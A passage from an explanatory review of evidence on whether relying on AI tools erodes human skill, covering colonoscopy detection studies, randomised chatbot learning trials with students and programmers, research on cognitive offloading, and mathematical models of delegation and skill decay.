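Neither study tested Bainbridge's worry about people who never worked without the machine. The Norwegian trainees had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and they did more without AI in the study's first phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, which compared three doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each trainee did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers then looked at the first 1,000 that each did without supervision or AI.

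The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, a flatter kind of growth that is easy to miss. They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the scope, though these times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught these doctors to look carefully. Even false alarms may have helped, because the trainees had to inspect the spot and decide whether the AI was right.

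This result is the opposite of a failure to acquire skill, but it comes from six doctors at one centre, who had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to their training. The 6,000 patients make the result look more certain than it is. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three doctors could easily differ by five percentage points by chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials, which is stronger evidence, but it measures how trainees perform while using AI.

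Even so, the idea is plausible for this kind of tool. A trainee who gets a box around a possible polyp still has to practise handling the camera and judging what is in the box, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a finished essay may practise writing very little.

### What a decisive trial would need

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the loss and that there is no established remedy. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. A trial could also randomly assign hospitals to get AI now or a year later, as the Veterans Health Administration did with its devices. It would measure every doctor's unaided detection before the trial starts.

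During the year, doctors with AI would work without it on randomly chosen days. Researchers would then remove the AI for several months and keep measuring. If unaided detection fell more in the hospitals with AI than in the others, seasonal variation or a national change in screening could not easily explain the difference. If detection recovered after the AI was removed, the loss was temporary. The trial would need to include both trainees and experienced doctors, and follow them long enough to see whether either group gets steadily worse.

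Such a study would also have to be large. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% takes about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group, and more once the researchers allow for differences between doctors and hospitals. The Polish study had 648 unaided examinations after AI was introduced. The US trial analysed more than 35,000 examinations at facilities with AI after it was deployed, but had no record of which examinations used it, so the trial's data can't settle the question.

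Detection rates alone wouldn't show why doctors had got worse. Researchers could record withdrawal time automatically to find out whether doctors were searching less carefully. Kafetzis (2025) found that doctors' own estimates were off by an average of 4.2 minutes, compared with 2.2 minutes for an AI measurement. Software described in Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) rates the quality of an examination from its video. Researchers could also show doctors the same recorded clips before and after a year with AI and ask them to point out the polyps. Every doctor would then face the same test, and changes in the patients couldn't affect the score.

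The trial should also count large adenomas and cancers separately. Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny, so a higher detection rate may no longer mean that a doctor is preventing more cancer. In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors from serious lesions. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20 millimetres, too large for AI to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

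A conclusive result would help hospitals decide whether doctors need regular practice without AI, as pilots need a minimum number of landings. But doctors who have never used AI are getting harder to find. The Veterans Health Administration has already decided to buy AI devices for all its facilities. It could still switch them off for randomly chosen doctors to see whether their unaided detection recovers, but those doctors would probably miss some adenomas that the AI would have helped them find.

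## Students and programmers who lose access to a chatbot

In the colonoscopy studies, a change in the patients could be mistaken for a change in the doctors' skill. Researchers who study chatbots can mostly avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, then taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test. But most of these experiments test people within an hour or so of their first question to the AI, and the longest delay in the main trials is 45 days.

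### Tests given minutes later

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 adults in the United States for three trials. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer immediately by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group solved 73%. The AI group also skipped 20%, compared with 11% for the control group. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

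The first trial probably overstated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 41 of the 163 controls but only six of the 191 AI users, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. In the second trial, with 667 people, the researchers screened everyone on three easy problems before the AI was available. The difference shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for controls, which was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not significant.

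In the third trial, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. After only five questions with AI, the AI group got 76% of the final three right, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. In all three trials, skipping rose by about half as much as correct answers fell, so the AI groups made more mistakes as well as giving up more often.

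These results may reflect a lack of practice as much as damage. People get better at fractions by doing them, and the controls had just done 11 or 12 problems without help, seeing the correct solution after each mistake. People who asked the AI for answers missed that practice. This is a real drawback of delegation, but a few more problems might have made up for it. The trials ended after about 15 minutes, so they can't show how long the difference would have lasted.

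Shen and Tamkin tested whether using a chatbot keeps people from learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the complete solution, and the other half had the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The chatbot group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

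The gap was widest on debugging, perhaps because the programmers without AI got more practice at it. In screen recordings, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had caused them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task in time, yet their group still understood the library better. Working code was a poor sign of what the programmer knew, as it was for the students who built a game with a coding agent.

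In other experiments, the benefit of AI disappeared when people lost access to it, but they were not left clearly worse off. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 211 people played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players with AI averaged 27.3 discs at the end of the assisted round, compared with 21.5 for players without it, but had no reliable advantage once the AI was gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped while people were using it but led to neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

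In the game, the better people did with AI, the worse they tended to do without it (a correlation of −0.31). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* also found that scores with AI overestimated how well people would later do without it, while the practice scores of people who hadn't asked for AI slightly underestimated their later performance.

### Tests given days or weeks later

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of whether these differences show up in exams, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers. A second used a version that teachers had helped design, which gave hints but not the solution. A third used traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

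Tsipursky reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the answer-giving chatbot than in the control group, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used the answer-giving chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group. These results are good evidence that a different chatbot design can prevent harm, but weaker evidence that AI tutoring is better than a textbook.

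*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the trial with the longest delay before testing. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or with traditional sources, and gave them two weeks. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise 20-question test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%.

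The ChatGPT group spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work and the other group spent 5.8, so part of the gap may come from studying less. When Barcaui allowed for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5. The adjusted figure is less reliable than the original comparison because AI use affected how long students worked.

The trial has other weaknesses. Nearly 30% of the students never took the test, and nobody checked whether the traditional group had avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered the full set, so many questions may have been about things students had only heard in a classmate's talk. Nobody tested the students straight after the presentations. Barcaui's article includes curves in which the AI group forgets faster, but these are drawn from an assumed 100% at the start to the scores on day 45. The AI group may have learned less in the first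 place.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the control group's 50%, although this difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They also wrote somewhat better essays at this second session, when nobody had AI.

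Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out the students who admitted cheating, the gain fell by almost half. The researchers found no cheating at the second session, so this problem doesn't affect the result a week later.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar result when they pooled 14 other experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Many of the studies used specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the benefit of the ordinary chatbots most students use. But it rules out the simple claim that learning with AI makes people worse.

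Time spent may explain much of the disagreement. At Middlebury, the AI and control groups both worked for nearly the full 35 minutes, and the AI group spent some of the time it saved on writing reading and searching instead. In Brazil, students with AI were able to stop early and did so. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as everyone else did just as well. They warn that their own trial can't show whether AI raises learning in ordinary life, where students who finish early can do something else.

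*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that aren't, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI reduced study time and learning. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the study covers a far longer period than any of the trials.

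### Work that AI replaces and work that it prompts

Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model of why the same chatbot could help one student and harm another. In their model, a student divides effort between research and writing. Both produce knowledge, which also improves the essay. If the student uses AI as a tutor, the student learns more from each minute of reading, so reading becomes more worthwhile. If AI writes the essay, the student's knowledge no longer improves it, so a student who cares only about the grade has little reason to read.

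The model implies that incentives matter. At Middlebury, every correct test answer earned students a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how many problems they solved, and Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. People in those two trials had less reason to learn, so they may have been more tempted to delegate than someone with an exam or a career at stake.

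The recordings from Shen and Tamkin's trial show how much people differed in their use of the same chatbot.

| What programmers did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
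| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, and those who had the chatbot write or fix their code did much worse. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so thinking seems to matter, rather than time spent typing. The groups were tiny, though, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning new libraries anyway.

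Liu and colleagues' second trial has the same problem, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people who had access to AI and never used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, who also worked without AI. Having a chatbot and not using it can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably better or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy screening problems did not differ significantly. Similar differences may explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, so the result is not clear support for hints.

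Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tried to address this by matching people on ability. They analysed 132 adults who solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone for another eight. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed the correct position of one object or three, for a small deduction in points.

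Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. Non-users who had started at a similar level placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users did no worse than the non-users matched to them, and perhaps slightly better. Matching reduces the differences between the groups but doesn't remove them, because two people with the same score after eight minutes can still learn at different speeds, and someone who is struggling will ask for more help.

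The comparison that Wu and colleagues randomised found a milder effect. People who could reveal three objects did about as well in the last phase as people who had no help. People who could reveal only one did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). A tool that gives away less doesn't necessarily make people think more. Wu and colleagues think the smaller hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and it sometimes repeated what a clue had already told them.

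The best test of the distinction is an experiment that randomly steers people towards different ways of using the same tool, because the participants don't choose how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish trial. Researchers steered students by methods such as giving hints in place of answers, fixing the sequence of prompts, or requiring notes. In four of the six, students steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, students learned no more from a guided tutor than from ChatGPT, and written advice made students paste in questions less often but didn't raise their exam scores. How people use AI seems to affect what they learn, but telling them to use it well may not be enough.

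AI can also teach people while they do their jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company as it introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. According to Tsipursky, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved the most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best agents.

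An agent who gets a suggested reply has to decide whether it fits, send it or change it, and then deal with the customer's response. That is a good way to learn, and Tsipursky suggests it may be why the agents kept some of what they gained while students who copied solutions did not. No study has tested this explanation directly. The outages were not a randomized experiment, and they provide little evidence about what agents would remember after a year without the AI.

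Results vary in other kinds of work. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies, one of writing tasks and one of consultants doing data science, in which people did better with AI but lost the improvement when they had to work without it. This means they gained no lasting skill, but it doesn't mean they became less capable than before. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from the drafts. If so, that casts doubt on the idea that juniors can learn a profession by reviewing what AI produces, though the customer-support study suggests that beginners can sometimes learn the most.

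It also matters whether people notice that they aren't learning, because those who notice can change their habits. In the game experiment, players who had used AI rated their unaided play higher than the control group rated theirs, even though they had no reliable advantage. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI guessed that it had added 3 percentage points to their final test scores, close to the actual 3.9. Students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have added 25.5.

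### Learned skills and basic mental capacities

A fall in fraction scores is much narrower than a fall in intelligence, but a much-discussed brain study seemed to connect the two. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked in the ChatGPT users, and they had trouble quoting from essays they had just handed in. New Scientist described research showing that over-reliance on AI while learning "reduces brain connectivity".

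Less brain activity during an easier task isn't evidence of harm. Someone using a calculator presumably does less mental arithmetic too. To test for lasting effects, the MIT researchers held a fourth session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written alone used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part, split between the two groups. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written without tools, but they had also had less practice writing without tools during the study.

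The study gives little reason to think that ChatGPT damages the brain. Its sample was so small that a few unusual recordings could change the result, a limitation Liu and colleagues also note, and nobody knows how a given drop in connectivity would affect someone's ability to write or think. The trouble with quoting is easier to interpret, and it fits the finding from the programming trials that people know less about work that AI did for them.

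*Is AI making us stupid?*, a review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, concludes that people who hand a learned skill to AI risk losing it or never learning it, but that their basic abilities are probably more resilient. Skills are things people get better at through practice, such as algebra or flying an aeroplane, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*. Basic abilities include attention and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

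The argument relies on research into cognitive training. People who practise a memory task get better at it, but Cash and colleagues report that the improvement is highly specific and doesn't spread to thinking in general. If a lot of extra practice does so little to raise basic abilities, losing some practice probably won't lower them much. A person could forget how to do long division, for example, and still have the same working memory.

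This inference is reasonable, but it isn't a direct test of AI's effects. An ability that is hard to improve in adults could still depend on what people do as children, and the review leaves open whether AI carries particular risks in early childhood. Average intelligence test scores also differ between people born in different decades, so surroundings can affect something broader than a single skill.

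People whose basic abilities, such as memory and attention, remain intact may still struggle without the tool. The airline pilots who lost track of where they were without a flight computer presumably had good memories but lacked practice using them for that task. A programmer with excellent attention who has never learned to debug has much the same problem when AI code fails. But intact abilities should make it easier to learn or relearn the skill.

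Some people have a broader fear that a lifetime of using devices weakens the mind ("digital dementia"), while others think devices help to preserve it ("technological reserve"). *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) compared these ideas by combining 57 studies of more than 411,000 adults over 50. According to ScienceAlert, people who used technology had a 58% lower risk of cognitive impairment, and their abilities declined 26% to 34% more slowly.

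UT Austin, where Benge works, says the link remained after the researchers accounted for education and income. But the data are observational, and people whose memory is starting to fail may stop using computers, which would make technology look protective even if it had no effect. The studies also covered digital technology in general, and their participants grew up before most of it existed. The findings are evidence against the claim that using digital devices inevitably causes cognitive decline, but they can't show how chatbots affect people who have always had them.

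None of the trials can show that either, because they lasted from minutes to months, not generations. Nearly all participants were adults or teenagers who had learned to read, write and calculate before they had a chatbot. No trial followed children into adulthood or looked at what they later taught anyone else. A small loss after one session might disappear by the next morning, or it might accumulate if each piece of work a student delegates makes the next one harder to do alone. Researchers have so far explored that second possibility mainly with mathematical models.

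## When growing reliance and falling skill feed each other

Some researchers worry that the skill losses seen in short trials could compound. As a person's unaided work gets worse, the AI looks better by comparison, so the person delegates more and practises less. Mathematical models can show when such a loop would keep getting worse and when it would level off, but not whether it is happening to real people.

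### One learner and one AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, such as a student with maths problems every week. The model uses four main quantities:

- Skill (s) is how well the person does the tasks alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance.
- Delegation (p) is the share of tasks the person hands to the AI.
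- AI skill (a) is how well the AI does the tasks, on the same scale.
- Decay strength (d) is how strongly skill fades through delegation, compared with how strongly it grows through practice.

Skill changes according to this equation:

change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d × p × s]

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The term d × p × s represents decay, which is larger when people delegate more and when they have more skill to lose. Multiplying by s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows the change near either end.

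Delegation has its own equation:

change in delegation = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how badly the person does alone and (1 − a)² how badly the AI does. The person delegates more when the AI does better and less when it does worse, and the number k sets how quickly they adjust. People in this model only compare results, and don't think about the future or enjoy being good at something.

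Suppose a teacher fixes the share of tasks delegated to AI, p, at one third, and decay strength, d, is 2. Skill then settles where learning and decay balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + d × p), which is 0.5. Beginners climb to that level and experts sink to it. If the teacher allowed AI for half the tasks, everyone would end up at 0.33, and if the teacher banned it, everyone would eventually reach 1. Delegation lowers the level where skill settles, but that level is predictable, and skill stops falling once it gets there.

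In this case, people choose how much to delegate, and the AI has a skill of 0.5. A person with the same skill who delegates a third of the tasks is still in balance, because learning matches decay and the AI does no better than they do. But the balance is unstable. If their skill slips slightly, the AI does better than they do, so they delegate more, practise less and slip further. If their skill rises slightly, they delegate less and keep improving. Nearly everyone ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and unable to do the task alone.

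A boundary runs through the balance point and separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It is a tipping point because people who cross it don't come back by themselves. Two people who start close together but on opposite sides end up at opposite extremes.

Early progress doesn't show which side a person is on. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, at the default adjustment speed (k = 3), someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates a third of the tasks first improves to about 0.42, because they still practise enough to learn. But the AI does better than they do, so they keep delegating more, and their skill eventually starts falling towards zero. The quality of the work they hand in doesn't collapse, because by then the AI does all of it.

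### Why better AI and less experience both raise the risk

When AI skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the balance point moves to a human skill of 0.8, with only 1/9 of tasks delegated. People now have to be much better before their own work beats the AI's, and holding skill at 0.8 takes more practice than holding it at 0.5. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a fifth of the tasks would become fully skilled with the weaker AI but would lose the skill with the better one.

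Huang and Vishnoi prove that this holds generally. Improving the AI never moves anyone from the low-skill outcome to the high-skill one, and a sufficiently skilled AI will make a person dependent unless they start with complete mastery or delegate nothing. As the AI approaches perfection, the share of tasks a person can delegate without becoming dependent approaches zero.

Beginners are more at risk of becoming dependent because the AI outperforms them for longer, which gives them a reason to delegate just when they most need practice. When the equations are solved numerically with an AI skill of 0.5 and the default settings, a person with a skill of 0.2 becomes dependent if they start out delegating more than about 7% of tasks. The limit is about 24% for a skill of 0.4 and 62% for a skill of 0.8. Even an expert who is much better than the AI can become dependent if they start out delegating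 most of their work, because their skill fades before they have cut back enough.

Another of Huang and Vishnoi's results is less convincing. They prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with access to it than they would without it, however large the early gain. But they assume that practice alone eventually takes everyone to perfect performance, so a person without AI always overtakes the AI. That can't happen where the AI is already better than any human could become. In that case, people who delegated everything would still lose the skill, but their work would be better than if they had kept practising.

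### A population that copies success

People also decide how to work by watching others. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. The benefit of working alone is proportional to the person's skill, which gradually rises towards 1 for as long as they keep working alone. Working with AI gives everyone the same benefit, but the skill of those who do it gradually falls towards a floor.

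People sometimes compare their pay with a randomly chosen person's, and they are more likely to copy that person's way of working if it pays better. Occasionally they switch for no particular reason.

The model also includes a penalty when everyone's AI-assisted work looks alike. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI improved people's short stories but made them more similar. If editors reward originality, an AI-assisted story is worth less when thousands of other writers use the same AI, which discourages adoption. The penalty probably matters much less in work such as fixing software bugs, where a correct answer is just as useful when it resembles everyone else's.

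As AI use spreads, average skill falls, so working alone pays less and more people turn to AI. The similarity cost pushes the other way. In the simplest version of the model, which treats everyone as having the average skill, the population can have two stable states only if

B(1 − f) − c > 8m

B is the payoff a fully skilled person gets from working alone, and f is the skill that long-term AI users keep, so B(1 − f) is how much the payoff from working alone would fall if the whole population lost its practice. c is how much similarity reduces the payoff from using AI when everyone uses it, and m is the rate of random switching, which tends to mix the two groups. The condition requires lost skill to reduce the payoff from working alone by more than similarity reduces the payoff from using AI, with a small margin for random switching. In the main example, B is 1, f is 0, c is 0.25 and m is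 0.002, so the left side is 0.75 and the right side is only 0.016.

If the benefit of using AI rises slowly from a low level, AI stays rare at first because nearly everyone works alone with close to full skill and earns close to 1. Once the benefit passes about 0.925, adoption jumps and average skill collapses. If the benefit then falls, perhaps because AI companies raise their prices, most people no longer have the skill to earn much alone. They therefore keep using AI below 0.925 and return to working alone only when the benefit drops below about 0.325, not far above the level at which the similarity cost would cancel it out.

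This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. At a benefit of 0.6, for example, a population could be highly skilled with little AI use or unskilled with heavy AI use, depending on its past. Undoing the change that caused the jump would not be enough to reverse the jump.

The gap between 0.325 and 0.925 is probably too wide, because people don't all have the average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues gave each of 4,000 simulated people a skill level based on their own history of practice, the gap narrowed to between about 0.79 and 0.96. People who work alone stay in practice and remain more skilled than average, so others can see them earning well and copy them, which makes it easier for the population to recover.

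The range depends on how long people stick with one way of working. In the example above, skills adapted about as quickly as people changed how they worked. If people stuck with one way of working for about four times as long as it takes an unpractised skill to halve, the two separate states would disappear, and adoption would rise and fall along the same path.

But this version of the model may make recovery look too easy, because people in it copy a successful expert without considering whether they have the expert's skill. Someone who has used AI for years might see an expert earning well without it and stop using it too, even though they would earn very little at first. A real person would probably notice this and keep using AI. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule for switching could change their results.

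### How a population divides

Average skill doesn't show how sharply a population is divided. Frigerio and colleagues simulated populations of 3,000 people in which everyone began fully skilled, about 40% used AI at any time, and average skill settled near 0.6. If people switched often between AI and working alone, most ended up near that average, but if they kept to one way of working for long enough, most ended up close to either full skill or none. A survey that measured only AI use and average skill would have produced about the same results in both cases.

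Everyone in these simulations had the same talent and learned at the same rate. Chance and imitation led people into different ways of working, and practice then made their skills diverge. Sticking with one way of working divides people, but it also makes the whole population less likely to get stuck relying on AI, because it preserves a group of experts for others to copy. A policy that reduces one problem could therefore make the other worse.

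In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people diverge because they start on different sides of the boundary. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes another way this can happen, when people differ in how well they can judge unreliable AI output. Those with an early advantage put in more effort, which builds their skill further, while others put in less and fall behind. This would fit the patent-drafting experiment, in which only the senior lawyers' unaided work improved.

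The models describe three different ways a population could divide, but they aren't independent evidence that it will, because they all assume that people who rely on AI practise less or put in less effort, and lose skill as a result. If that assumption is wrong for a given kind of work, the models give no reason to expect a division there.

### How realistic the assumptions are

In both main models, skill always returns with practice, which makes the trap much less alarming than permanent damage. People at the low-skill extreme can still learn, but they stay there because they see no reason to practise. If a school took the AI away for long enough, its students would regain the skill, and they might keep it even after the AI was returned.

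The equations also treat someone who has lost a skill the same as someone who never had it. If lapsed experts relearn faster than beginners learn, recovery would be easier than the models predict. Frigerio and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that in some fields relearning gets harder after long disuse.

How fast a skill fades also matters. Frigerio and colleagues cite earlier research implying that unused cognitive skills halve in weeks to months. Aouad and colleagues find that better AI can lower long-run productivity when skills decay quickly, and they think this is more likely for new or advanced skills than for basic ones. The airline pilots' hand flying held up much better than their ability to navigate without a computer, so even skills within one job may fade at different rates.

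AI can also teach people. Huang and Vishnoi included this in their model by adding a term that pulls people's skill towards the AI's level when they delegate. With an AI skill of 0.8 and a teaching effect as strong as the decay, people who delegated everything would keep a skill of 0.4 instead of falling to zero. The model still had two outcomes, but people kept more skill in the worse one, and a strong enough teaching effect would bring them close to the AI's level.

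In the population model, teaching would raise the floor f, the share of full skill that long-term AI users keep. In the main example, the two stable states disappear if f is above about 73%, or about 47% once people have individual skills that adapt about as fast as they switch. Nobody knows which jobs would meet that standard, but some might, judging by the customer-support agents who kept some of their improvement when their AI went down. If people learned more working with AI than alone, as students did on average in the 14 pooled experiments, AI users would become the more skilled group and the loop would run in the other direction.

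People may also value skill for itself. They still learn chess, although computers have played it better than any human for decades. Huang and Vishnoi represent this motive by adding a penalty for delegation, which could also stand for a rule or an inconvenience. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 on the model's scale of errors makes people behave as if the AI's skill were 0.5. The balance point then moves from 1/9 of tasks back to 1/3. So a person who cares enough about a skill can keep it, even with a very good AI available.

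Employers have their own reasons to protect workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that plans ahead and knows its AI will sometimes fail. The firm keeps workers involved in tasks the AI does better, giving up some output now so that the workers can step in when the AI fails. Workers who can change jobs also prefer employers who build their skills. The paper also mentions that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

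This pressure wouldn't protect everyone equally. A firm that wants only a fallback trains its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain. A firm that has to compete for staff may favour its most skilled workers instead, which could widen the gap between skilled people and those who depend on AI. The firm also needs a fallback less when the AI is more reliable. Like the other models, this one is theoretical and doesn't show how much training firms will provide.

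### What the robustness checks can tell us

Huang and Vishnoi changed their model to test whether the two outcomes would remain possible. They let the AI's performance vary from task to task, added random noise to people's decisions, split skill into two parts that fade at different speeds, and let the AI improve over time. Both outcomes remained possible in every version, although some of these results rest on simulations rather than proofs. When people in the model overestimate the AI, more of them end up with low skill.

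The most informative change to the model made the AI's output depend partly on the user's skill, as it might when someone has to guide an AI through writing a paper. Beginners then got less out of the AI and had less reason to delegate, so they were less exposed to the feedback loop. Some skilled users became more exposed because the AI worked better for them. If the quality of AI-assisted work depended entirely on the user's skill, the loop would disappear.

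Frigerio and colleagues also varied how the penalty for similarity grows as more people use AI. If the penalty stays small until many people use AI and then rises steeply, a population can jump from working without AI to partial use. If it rises quickly at first and then levels off, the population can jump from partial to nearly complete use. Either jump can occur even when the simple condition for two stable states isn't met.

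These checks show that the results don't depend on the exact formulas. But they can't confirm the basic assumptions, because nearly every version assumes that people delegate more when it seems worthwhile and lose skill when they do.

Neither team fitted its model to long-run data. The decay strength of 2 and the values behind the jump at 0.925 were chosen for illustration, not measured. Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could estimate the numbers from records of people's work, but they demonstrate the method on four rounds of invented data. The models are useful for identifying which quantities matter, but they can't predict whether or when any real group will tip.

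### Interventions and tests

Huang and Vishnoi also tried interventions in their model. One made people cut back on using AI faster whenever they outperformed it. This protects more people overall, but in the equations it makes no difference to anyone less skilled than the AI, because they never get the evidence that would make them cut back, so it would do little for most beginners.

Another intervention was to penalise AI-written work that a teacher detects. With an AI skill of 0.8, catching every case would make people behave as if the AI's skill were about 0.55. This helps, but a real teacher would miss some cases and might accuse students who had done the work themselves. Delaying access to AI until people have practised looks more promising for beginners, since they would be more skilled when they start using it.

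In the population model, the most direct remedy is to keep people practising while they use AI, which raises the skill they retain. Rewarding originality also holds back adoption. Making AI output more varied, however, makes dependence harder to reverse, because it removes some of the disadvantage of everyone using AI. In one example, cutting the penalty for similarity from 0.25 to 0.10 meant that AI's benefit had to fall to 0.65, instead of 0.79, before people went back to working alone, while the point at which they first adopted AI in large numbers barely moved. Frigerio and colleagues don't conclude that AI output should be less varied, because variety has benefits that this calculation leaves out.

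Researchers could test both models by following people for months or years, recording how much they delegate to AI and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without it. If Huang and Vishnoi are right, people who start with similar skills should diverge according to how much they delegated early on, and a short delay in getting AI should have a lasting effect on those near the boundary. Finding that early reliance had no effect on later skill, after adjusting for starting skill, would count against their model. Frigerio and colleagues predict that the skill gap between AI users and others will be widest where people rarely change how they work.

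Even a successful test would not settle the question about generations, because both models follow the same people indefinitely, with no teachers, children or new recruits. They can show how people might lose a skill, but not whether the people who come after them would learn it.

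## Inuit wayfinding and satellite navigation

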